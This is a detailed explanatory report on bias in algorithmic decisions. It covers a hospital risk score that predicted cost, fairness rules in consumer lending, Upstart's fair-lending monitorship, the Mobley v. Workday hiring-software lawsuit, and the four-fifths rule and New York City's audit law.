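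Checking a score against patients' health can also miss large errors if the check compares only overall averages. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed synthetic records that the original researchers had released to imitate the confidential ones. It converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient would have. The average prediction was 1.35 and the actual average was 1.36. But the predictions were too low by an average of 0.78 conditions for one large group, patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high for healthier patients.

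That underestimated group contained 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients' records. Part of the racial gap therefore arose because the score understated illness among very sick patients of both races, and a larger share of Black patients were very sick. The rest was a gap between equally sick patients, since within the same group the score understated illness by 0.61 more conditions for Black patients than for white patients. A better target would also help sick white patients, although comparing racial averages would not show this.

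### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method each time and leaving out race. Only the target differed. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers tested each model on patients it had not seen and looked at the 3% with the highest predictions:

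| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Compared with the total-cost model, the model that predicted chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, and the patients it selected accounted for about 40% more illness but about a quarter less total spending. Whether the lower share of spending is a loss depends on the hospital's goal. Care management increases spending on primary care and help at home, and it can save money mainly by preventing emergencies. The chronic-conditions model did almost as well as the total-cost model on avoidable costs.

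The avoidable-cost model is even stronger evidence against the original target. It identified more avoidable spending, more illness and more Black patients than the total-cost model did, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had a good reason to stop predicting total cost.

The hospital's total-cost target was a poor match for the program's purpose, so replacing it made the selection both fairer and better by medical standards. In Broward County, by contrast, the court's safety objective conflicted with demographic parity.

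With a fixed number of places, however, the change would mean that some patients with high costs but fewer illnesses lose theirs, and most of them would be white. A better target also does not remove the mathematical conflict between fairness criteria, because Black patients at this hospital had more chronic conditions on average (1.9) than white patients (1.2).

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Comparing people with the same scores, the company found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The two teams then changed the algorithm's target to an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same training process and the same inputs, which excluded race. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. In 2019 the teams were planning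 to include the improvement in a future version of the product. According to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, the researchers worked with the company without pay and offered other developers free help.

### Remedies that keep the old target

Doctors made many of the enrollment decisions and could see information that the score left out, but this did little to correct the score's mistakes. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9%.

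Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, quotes a guide in which Obermeyer and co-authors advise developers to focus on what a model predicts rather than on changing its inputs. They argue that if a model predicts the right thing, race and zip code may help it predict that more accurately.

When a developer is stuck with a proxy, though, the inputs matter a great deal. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that adding information can make such a model worse. Take a model that predicts the proxy as well as its inputs allow, and give it one more input. Its average squared error in predicting the true outcome changes by:

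**Change in error = (variance the new input adds to the predictions) − 2 × (covariance of the new predictions with the true outcome)**

Both quantities are averages among people with the same original inputs. In the hospital, the proxy is next year's spending, the true outcome is illness, and the new input might be past spending. Among equally ill patients, those who spent more last year will probably spend more next year too, so adding past spending makes the predictions vary more and the first term is positive. If those patients will not be any sicker than the others, the covariance is zero and does not offset the first term, so the model gets better at predicting cost but worse at predicting illness.

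Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on the synthetic hospital records. They trained one model to predict cost from all the available data, and another to predict it from current health alone, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients. This approach could help a hospital that lacks good data on health outcomes to train on. But the developer has to judge how each input relates to an outcome that the data may not contain, and a wrong guess could make the model worse.

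### Objections and limits

The detailed results come from a single academic hospital and compare only Black and white patients. The manufacturer replicated them nationally, which largely resolves the concern that this hospital was unusual, at least for people with commercial insurance. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) trained models to predict high spending in a nationally representative survey and found a similar bias, which they reduced significantly with standard mitigation methods.

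A more serious objection is that the replacement target may also be biased. A chronic condition enters the medical record only after someone diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes example, Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than white patients with the same health-related attributes. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses therefore underestimates Black patients' true risk, even if it predicts the diagnoses perfectly. Giving the model each patient's race does not fix this, because the error is in the outcome it learns from. If the same thing happened at the hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues understated how much sicker Black patients were. The test results they used partly protect against this problem, but only for patients who had the tests.

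Modenesi and colleagues found that a model trained on chronic conditions removed most of the racial gap in the synthetic data, leaving a small gap of 0.13 conditions overall. They also found that a newly trained cost model overestimated women's number of conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a disparity that the debate about race had missed. Changing the target to health eliminated it.

Even with a perfect measure of illness, a hospital would not know which patients the program would help most. A care manager may be unable to help some very sick patients, but might keep others with fewer conditions out of the hospital. The original researchers accepted the hospitals' assumption that patients with greater needs benefit more, and did not test it.

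### Regulators, insurers and vendors since 2019

On October 25, 2019, New York's financial regulator and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended its cost model and replied that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care, which doctors could then address. *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* (Gaul and Potesky, 2024) explains that the guidance the financial regulator adopted in July 2024 on insurers' use of AI addressed underwriting and pricing. Choosing patients for extra care is neither of these, but insurers use algorithms for that too. One insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) described using them in almost every part of its business, including care management.

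The main federal response came in 2024, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updated its rule against discrimination in health care under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which include risk prediction tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* (2024). It bars hospitals and insurers from discriminating through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, according to the text in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*.

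That second duty fits this case badly. Impact Pro left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital's search would find it, but for reasons unrelated to the bias. In a letter about what counts as reasonable effort, HHS suggested asking vendors which inputs their tools use, but the answer may not reveal that a score predicts spending.

Hospitals had to comply by May 1, 2025. The American College of Radiology told its members that by then HHS had changed its priorities, taken down some of its online guidance and begun a major reorganization, which made its enforcement plans less clear.

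In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination in programs that receive federal money. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The change removes the most direct Title VI argument against a cost-based score that excludes race and was not designed to disadvantage Black patients, because such a score is a typical disparate-impact case. LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, notes that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already prevented patients from bringing such claims themselves.

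HHS argued that the old rules gave hospitals an incentive to make decisions by race to avoid trouble with regulators. Democrats on the House education committee objected, in *Ranking Member Scott Statement on ED and HHS Eliminating Disparate Impact Provisions* (2026), that harmful policies would now go unexamined. HHS's argument is weaker here than it would be for racial quotas, because the manufacturer's test removed most of the bias without using race, and a hospital could defend the new target on medical grounds alone. The July change does not affect the Section 1557 rule on decision tools. After a court struck down that rule's gender-identity provisions, HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against race discrimination.

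## Consumer loans: when a fairness rule leaves borrowers worse off

A loan can hurt the person who receives it, which a place in a care program is unlikely to do. If a borrower defaults, the lender loses money and the borrower's credit record suffers, which makes the next loan harder to get. A fairness rule that gets more loans to a disadvantaged group can therefore leave its members worse off. Under some conditions, a fairness rule can even reduce the number of loans the group gets.

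### Two break-even points

A lender that earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, so it refuses everyone below that.

Borrowers have a break-even point too. Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting removes 150. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is p, the expected change is:

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

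A loan lowers a borrower's expected score when the probability of repayment, p, is below two-thirds. The lender refuses people with p between 67% and 80%, even though a loan would raise their scores on average.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of comparison to study fairness rules. Its model covers one round of lending and averages the score changes across a group, counting refused applicants as unchanged. The table applies the model to an invented group of 100 applicants. The lender approves those most likely to repay first.

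| Applicants approved | Chance of repaying among those added | Average score change in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40 | 70% | +12.0 |
| 70 | 50% | +0.8 |
| 100 | 30% | −24.0 |

The profit-maximizing lender stops at 20 loans, but the group would do best with 40. At 70 loans, the group gains less than it would have with no fairness rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 100 loans, its average score falls, which they call active harm.

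The lender also has a second group of 900 applicants, of whom 70% have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Demographic parity requires it to approve the same share of both groups. It approves 70% of each, because turning away hundreds of profitable applicants in the large group would cost more than making bad loans in the small one. The small group's average gain drops from 10.5 points to less than one. The same rule would have helped the small group if the lender had approved 40% of each.

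Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how the scores are distributed. Demographic parity sometimes lowers the average when equal opportunity does not. Profit maximization cannot lower the average as long as the lender's break-even score is at least as high as the borrower's. This guarantee doesn't hold if the lender charges enough interest to profit from loans that will probably hurt borrowers.

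The danger of lending too much is smaller when the lender underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, because it then starts from too few loans. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct policy of maximizing the group's score gain while limiting the lender's loss of profit. In the example, this would mean approving about 40 people. The policy requires a good estimate of how a loan affects each borrower, and a credit score is only a proxy for a borrower's well-being. Someone who used a loan to repair the car she drives to work may be better off even if she later misses payments.

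The same effects over time can benefit the lender. An applicant at the 80% break-even point costs the lender nothing on average, and a loan raises her expected score by 30 points. If she applies again, she may be a better customer. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked when a lender would be better off with a fairer policy once borrowers' scores had changed. If the policy never reduces any group's approvals, the lender gains whenever disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point would later cost it less if approved than if refused. If the policy may also cut approvals for the advantaged group, that gain has to exceed the lender's loss on the advantaged group. On data from FICO, the company behind a widely used US credit score, lenders that gave fairness only a small weight would have done better by giving it more.

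Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender that measures success by accuracy instead of profit may appear to improve because its borrowers have become worse risks, which makes their defaults easier to predict.

### When accuracy costs money

These models take the quality of the lender's predictions as given, but a lender has to pay for the data, experiments and staff that produce them. In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) let the lender choose how much to invest in them. They compare equal treatment (one threshold for everyone) with an equal-opportunity rule.

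In their model, good applicants would repay and bad ones would default. Each applicant belongs to a protected group or a "regular" one. If the lender invests nothing, the scores of good and bad applicants alike are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and tell it nothing. An investment of s separates them:

- Bad applicants' scores run from 0 to 1 − γs.
- Good applicants' scores run from γs to 1.

Here γ, the rate at which the software learns about a group, is higher for the regular group. Equal opportunity then requires the lender to set a lower threshold for the protected group, whose good applicants have more widely spread scores.

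This example uses their formulas with invented numbers. The learning rate γ is 1 for the regular group and 0.5 for the protected group. The groups are the same size, and half of each would repay. A good loan earns the lender 2 and a bad one loses it 2.4. Investing s costs 1.225 × s/(1 − s), in units that set the size of each group to 1.

| | Equal treatment | Equal opportunity, same investment | Equal opportunity, lender's preferred investment |
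|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in accuracy (s) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Good regular applicants approved | 67% | 67% | 38% |
| Good protected applicants approved | 50% | 67% | 38% |
| Bad protected applicants approved | 25% | 42% | 22% |
| Lender's profit (equal treatment = 100) | 100 | 33 | 60 |

If the lender keeps investing the same amount in accuracy, equal opportunity helps the protected group's good applicants, but it also forces the lender to approve more bad ones, and profit falls by two-thirds. The lender can recover part of the loss by spending less on accuracy. Its scores are then less informative, so it raises both thresholds. Good applicants in both groups now have the same chance of approval, but that chance is lower than either group's was under equal treatment.

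The lender spends less on accuracy because the rule reduces the return on it, an effect Fu and colleagues compare to a tax on learning. Better predictions allow a lender to lower its thresholds safely and make more loans. But under equal opportunity, it has to lower the protected group's threshold by more than the regular group's, which brings in more bad applicants.

They prove that, in the case they focus on, equal opportunity never increases the lender's investment, its profit or the share of good regular applicants it approves. The protected group loses good loans only when the expected loss from its bad applicants is high enough compared with the expected profit from its good ones. If the expected loss and profit were equal, the lender would have no reason to cut its investment, and the protected group would gain.

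The result depends heavily on the gap in learning rates. Fu and colleagues offer evidence of such a gap from 3,776 loan applications on the lending platform Prosper, where their best model correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of men and 65% of women. They also assume that scores are evenly spread and that approving everyone in either group would lose money. Their main results held when they gave the groups equal default rates or different sizes, and when approving more people from a group improved later predictions about it.

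A less realistic assumption is that one investment serves both groups. A real lender can buy data that mainly improves its predictions for the protected group. An equal opportunity rule might encourage that spending, because the rule costs the lender less when the learning gap is smaller. The model shows that a fairness rule can discourage investment, but a regulator can't use it to predict how strongly a particular lender would react.

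### Rules that cannot see the group

Equal opportunity in this model uses separate thresholds, which are legally risky for US lenders. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) compares attribute-aware rules with attribute-blind ones. It studies the best possible decision rule for the available information, so poor training or too little data cannot explain the results.

A fairness rule that can use group membership raises the approval threshold for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged group. The rate that the fairness criterion equalizes, such as the approval rate under demographic parity, never falls for the disadvantaged group and never rises for the advantaged group. But the share of approved borrowers who repay cannot rise in the disadvantaged group, because anyone the rule adds is less likely to repay than those the lender already approved. More approvals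 can therefore lower the group's average credit score, as in Liu and colleagues' model. Fu and colleagues are more pessimistic about approvals because the lender in their model makes its predictions less accurate, while Yang and colleagues assume the predictions stay as accurate as possible.

An attribute-blind lender has to judge from an applicant's other characteristics which group she resembles. Under demographic parity, the best rule approves an applicant with characteristics x if:

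**Chance of repaying > c + λ × [P(A | x)/P(A) − P(B | x)/P(B)]**

Here c is the break-even point and λ is the strength of the fairness adjustment. P(A | x) is the share of people with characteristics x who belong to Group A, the advantaged group, and P(A) is Group A's share of all applicants. The bracket is positive for people who resemble Group A, which raises their threshold, and negative for people who resemble Group B, which lowers theirs. Yang and colleagues call candidates "masked" if they resemble the group they don't belong to. A masked member of Group B therefore faces a higher threshold, even though the rule is supposed to help her group.

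An invented example with 100 applicants in each group shows how this can hurt everyone. The lender again needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even.

| Profile | Chance of repaying | Applicants in Group A | Applicants in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 30 | 30 |
| Borderline | 81% | 60 | 20 |
| Weak | 40% | 10 | 50 |

Without a fairness rule, the lender approves strong and borderline applicants, so 90% of Group A and 50% of Group B get loans. An attribute-blind lender that approves all the strong applicants can achieve demographic parity only by approving the same share of borderline applicants as of weak ones. Approving weak applicants would be very expensive, and a borderline applicant earns just $50 on average, so the lender rejects both. Approval rates fall to 30% in each group. The 20 borderline applicants in Group B are masked, and they lose their loans because most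 people with their profile belong to Group A.

A lender that could use group membership would refuse 40 of Group A's borderline applicants and leave Group B's approvals unchanged, so both groups would have a 50% approval rate. Nobody in Group B would gain, because none of its refused applicants is close to the break-even point. This would still be leveling down, but only applicants in Group A would be worse off.

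Different repayment rates can reverse the result. If borderline applicants repaid 95% of the time and weak ones 78%, the attribute-blind lender would approve everyone, and both groups would get more loans. A regulator that requires blind decisions therefore needs to know who is close to the threshold to tell whether a fairness rule will help. Yang and colleagues cite several empirical studies that found leveling down in practice.

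### Equalizing something borrowers don't value

A regulator can also pick the wrong criterion. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, give an example in which a lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, so it breaks even at a two-thirds chance of repayment. Scaled up to 84 applicants per group, it works as follows:

- In Group A, 56 people have a 75% chance of repaying and 28 have a 25% chance.
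- In Group B, 28 people are certain to repay and 56 are certain to default.

The lender approves 56 people in Group A and 28 in Group B. If everyone values a loan equally, Group B is worse off. But suppose the regulator believes that only loans to repayers count, and imposes equal opportunity. By that measure Group B is ahead, since all 28 of its repayers get loans, compared with 42 of Group A's 49. The cheapest way for the lender to comply is to refuse four Group B borrowers who would have repaid. The share of Group B with a loan then falls from 1/3 to 2/7, and Group A gains nothing.

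This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem, because Group B counts as the advantaged group under equal opportunity. The example also assumes that a loan is as good for someone who will default as for someone who will repay, which Liu and colleagues would dispute. A regulator who agrees with them might defend the choice of criterion but not the result.

Regulators can avoid this without knowing exactly what borrowers value. Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that if a regulator's measure of welfare and the borrowers' own both show the same group as worse off before the rule takes effect, the rule cannot reduce that group's welfare. The theorem applies to lenders that are allowed to use group membership, and the basic model assumes that borrowers benefit on average from the loans they apply for. A regulator could at least check whether the plausible criteria identify the same group as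 disadvantaged. When they don't, as in this example, equalizing any one of them across groups is risky.

### Upstart's search for a fairer model

In these theories, the lender has one best model and meets a fairness rule by changing who gets approved. In practice, developers can often build many models that predict almost equally well but approve different people. By searching among them, developers may find one that narrows the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy. Detailed public evidence on such a search comes from Upstart, an online platform whose software uses unconventional data, including borrowers' education, to help banks and investors approve and price consumer loans.

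In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more for Upstart loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the monitor would look for less discriminatory practices that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". The parties later disagreed over what this required.

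Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average SAT and ACT scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, and adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as other colleges.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found no single input that acted as a close proxy for race. But the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The monitor treated this as a reason to look for alternatives, but not as proof of a violation.

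The monitor's team tried many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs, leaving out the rest, and adjusted the settings that control training. It retrained the model each time and measured its error and the approval gaps. It ruled out alternatives that would create a serious new disparity for another group, such as women or older applicants. Two candidates received the most attention:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
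|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller, with every group's ratio at 90% or higher |
| Ability to identify defaulters | About the same | Worse for high-risk borrowers |

The error points come from a confidential measure that combines the risks of default and early repayment, so they are useful mainly for comparing models.

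Both models would approve more Black applicants and increase the total number of loans, so neither narrowed the gap by leveling down. As far as the monitor could tell, Model 2 also avoided the harm that Liu and colleagues warn about, because it identified likely defaulters as well as Upstart's own model did. Model 4 missed more defaulters but was also less likely to flag people who would repay.

Upstart collects a fee for each loan that an applicant accepts, so its direct revenue would rise under either model. But the banks and investors that fund the loans would earn less, and might eventually take their money elsewhere. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, but the monitor found that the model overestimated defaults. The estimates therefore leave out any profit from applicants whom the model would wrongly refuse.

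A separate test suggests that a fairer model can be almost as accurate as the original at predicting the behavior of later borrowers. The monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, the difference was only 0.4 points, and the alternative did better on two of the five subsets.

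This evidence is encouraging but limited. The monitor used data through early 2021 to choose which inputs to drop, so the test does not fully show how well the alternative model would predict future outcomes. The test also covers only one quarter and only people who had received loans. Still, it shows why a lender should compare models on later loans before concluding that fairness is expensive.

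### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor did not recommend adopting Model 2 itself. It asked Upstart to apply the same method to future models, but the two sides could not agree on how much extra error was acceptable.

To test a model, Upstart divides its data into parts, trains the model on all but one, and measures the error on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the errors. The error varies from part to part, so the average is uncertain. With five parts, the monitor estimated a 68% chance that a new average would fall within 10 points of the original. It argued that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it chose to use the model, and should therefore accept any fairer model whose average error fell within the 10 points. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

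Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly on the same data. Suppose the existing model has errors of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 on five parts of the data, and a fairer model has an error 3 points higher on each. The monitor's method gives a margin of about 3.5 points around the existing model's average of 100, so the fairer model passes with an average of 103. But because the fairer model did worse on every part, Upstart would conclude that it really is less accurate.

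Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, but it is too strict for the monitor's question, which was whether the difference is big enough to matter to the business. The monitor's margin is awkward too, because it depends on how the test is run. With 15 parts instead of five, it shrinks to about 5 points, although the business hasn't changed. A limit based on what the lender already tolerates would be easier to defend. The monitor notes that some lenders accept a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure before they rebuild a model, and could allow the same drop for a fairer one. Upstart typically wants an improvement of at least one point before it updates its model, so it would struggle to justify rejecting a fairer model over a loss of less than a point.

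Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes the final impasse between Upstart and its monitor. Upstart argued that banks might tolerate less accurate models, but that its own business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor replied that developers build the original model to maximize the chosen accuracy measure, so alternatives will usually do slightly worse. A lender that insists on exactly equal accuracy would therefore rarely adopt one, the monitor said, and elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart said that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify. Both sides accepted that a court might take Upstart's view of the law.

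Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). It now tests for disparate impact before every model update and searches for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate falls below 90% of the comparison group's. It also developed a newer search technique in which a second model detects disparities and feeds them back into training. Because of the cost, it planned to use this technique for approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 80%. Upstart has called the gap for Black applicants an industry-wide problem that reflects decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

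Upstart also proposed a program that would offer lower interest rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified partly by their neighborhood. US lending law permitted such "special purpose credit programs" at the time, and each of Upstart's lending partners could have decided whether to take part. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to work on or endorse the proposal. Legal pressure to search for fairer models has also weakened since the monitorship ended, because federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer cover disparate impact.

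## Hiring software: applicants, employers, vendors and divided regulators

Upstart gave an outside monitor access to its model and records, but a job applicant who suspects that software turned her down has no such access and may not even know whether the employer used software. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, a large maker of human-resources software, over its tools for sorting job applications. *Mobley v. Workday* has become a leading US test of whether a company that makes hiring software can be liable for discrimination along with the employers that use it. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

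### What the software does

Employers that subscribe to Workday's recruiting service take applications through its platform and can switch on a feature called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts the skills from a job posting and an applicant's résumé, compares them, and grades the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes this description from Workday. The lawsuit also challenges Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, though many leave these features off, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the company's latest court filings.

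The match is a proxy for how well someone would do the job. It gives a recruiter with 500 applications a place to start, and employers pay for the time this saves. An applicant wants the employer to judge her ability, but a capable worker who describes her experience in unfamiliar terms could get a low grade.

### What Mobley alleges

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them, though he met the requirements. One job required the same qualifications as the work he was already doing for that company as a contractor. Another employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could infer his race and approximate age. He also alleges that the tools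 learn from biased data, and that the personality tests some employers require put people with depression at a disadvantage.

These claims appear in the same court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). On a motion to dismiss, a judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they make a plausible case. Judge Rita Lin thought a record of no successes with so many different employers was enough. That record would be weak proof, because if each application had an independent 1% chance of leading to an offer, an applicant would fail 100 times in a row about 37% of the time.

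### Can a vendor be liable?

Workday answered that US employment discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed that Workday is not an employment agency, because it doesn't seek out candidates. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. She ruled that Workday can be liable as its customers' agent if they have handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

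She distinguished this from ordinary office software. An employer might use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in choosing whom to hire. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. It seems that, without agent liability, nobody would be liable for such discrimination if the employer didn't know.

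After the ruling, the plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday acts as an agent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The federal case therefore depends on disparate impact.

### The age claim

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join a collective action for age discrimination. Unlike most class actions, a collective includes only people who opt in. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective, which Workday had speculated might cover hundreds of millions.

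The standard at this stage was lenient, and the main consequence of meeting it was that people received notice. Workday objected that employers use its tools differently and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin replied that the members had one important thing in common, because the same recommendation system had allegedly made them all compete on unequal terms. Common evidence could show whether that system disadvantages people over 40, however much weight a particular employer gave the system's grades.

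Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law protects only existing employees from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have read the law that way, as HR Dive reports, but Lin did not. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, supported the applicants, saying the issue was vital to older people trying to return to work, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records. A higher court could still end the age claim on this ground without examining the software.

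On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to reject the plaintiffs' proposed nationwide classes, which allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000, and that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. Workday also argues that, by their own statements, the plaintiffs were rejected or heard nothing both from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

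That comparison is awkward for the plaintiffs, but it cannot rule out age bias in the software, because it covers only people who joined a lawsuit after failing to get jobs. A better test would compare the grades and progress of older and younger applicants for similar jobs, with the features on and off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it. Graduation years on résumés might allow an estimate of age. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

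### The four-fifths rule

Statistical tests of hiring software usually begin with selection rates. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, and three other agencies adopted guidelines for judging hiring tests. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, which the lender in the first table failed. Under this rule, a group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's, should be at least 0.80.

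Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 men and 18 women:

- **Men's selection rate:** 50/200 = 25%
- **Women's selection rate:** 18/100 = 18%
- **Impact ratio:** 18%/25% = 0.72

Because 0.72 is below 0.80, federal agencies would generally treat this as evidence of disparate impact. Under the guidelines, the employer then has to validate the tool, for example by showing that people with higher scores do better at important parts of the job. An employer that validates the tool can usually keep using it.

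A ratio above 0.80 doesn't show that a process is fair, because the calculation counts only people who applied. If the employer rewrites its advertisement and 20 of the women the tool would have rejected don't apply, the women's selection rate rises to 18/80, or 22.5%. The ratio becomes 0.90 and the employer passes, although it has advanced the same 18 women. A platform that shows a job ad mostly to men could have a similar effect.

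The ratio also ignores qualifications. Suppose that 80 of the men and 40 of the women could do the job. A tool that advances 50 qualified men and picks 25 women at random selects 25% of each group, so its ratio is a perfect 1.00. But only about 10 of those women will be qualified. A qualified man has a 63% chance of advancing and a qualified woman has a 25% chance, so the tool fails equal opportunity. A low ratio can also wrongly suggest bias, if a smaller share of the women than of the men in the pool hold a license that the job really requires.

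With few applicants, a single decision can change the result. An employer that interviews 4 of 10 men and 1 of 5 women has a ratio of 0.50, and interviewing one more woman would raise it to 1.00. With many applicants, an employer can pass despite a gap that chance would almost never produce. If a platform advances 10% of 50,000 men and 8.5% of 50,000 women, it passes with a ratio of 0.85, but 750 fewer women advance than would at the men's rate. The guidelines allow for both situations, which is one reason to report a significance test along with the ratio.

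Pooling data from many customers can also hide disparities from a vendor. If one employer's version of a tool advances 40% of men and 20% of women, and another's advances 20% of men and 40% of women, the combined ratio is 1.00 when both employers have the same numbers of male and female applicants. Tested separately, each employer would fail with a ratio of 0.50.

### New York City's disclosure law

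New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must tell candidates in the city that they use it and have an independent auditor test it every year. They must post a summary of the results, including impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

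Local Law 144 sets no passing mark, so it lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. The law's supporters hoped that publicity would pressure employers and that applicants and their lawyers would use the figures. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so even a complete set of published audits would provide no evidence about the claim against Workday, which 15,000 people have joined.

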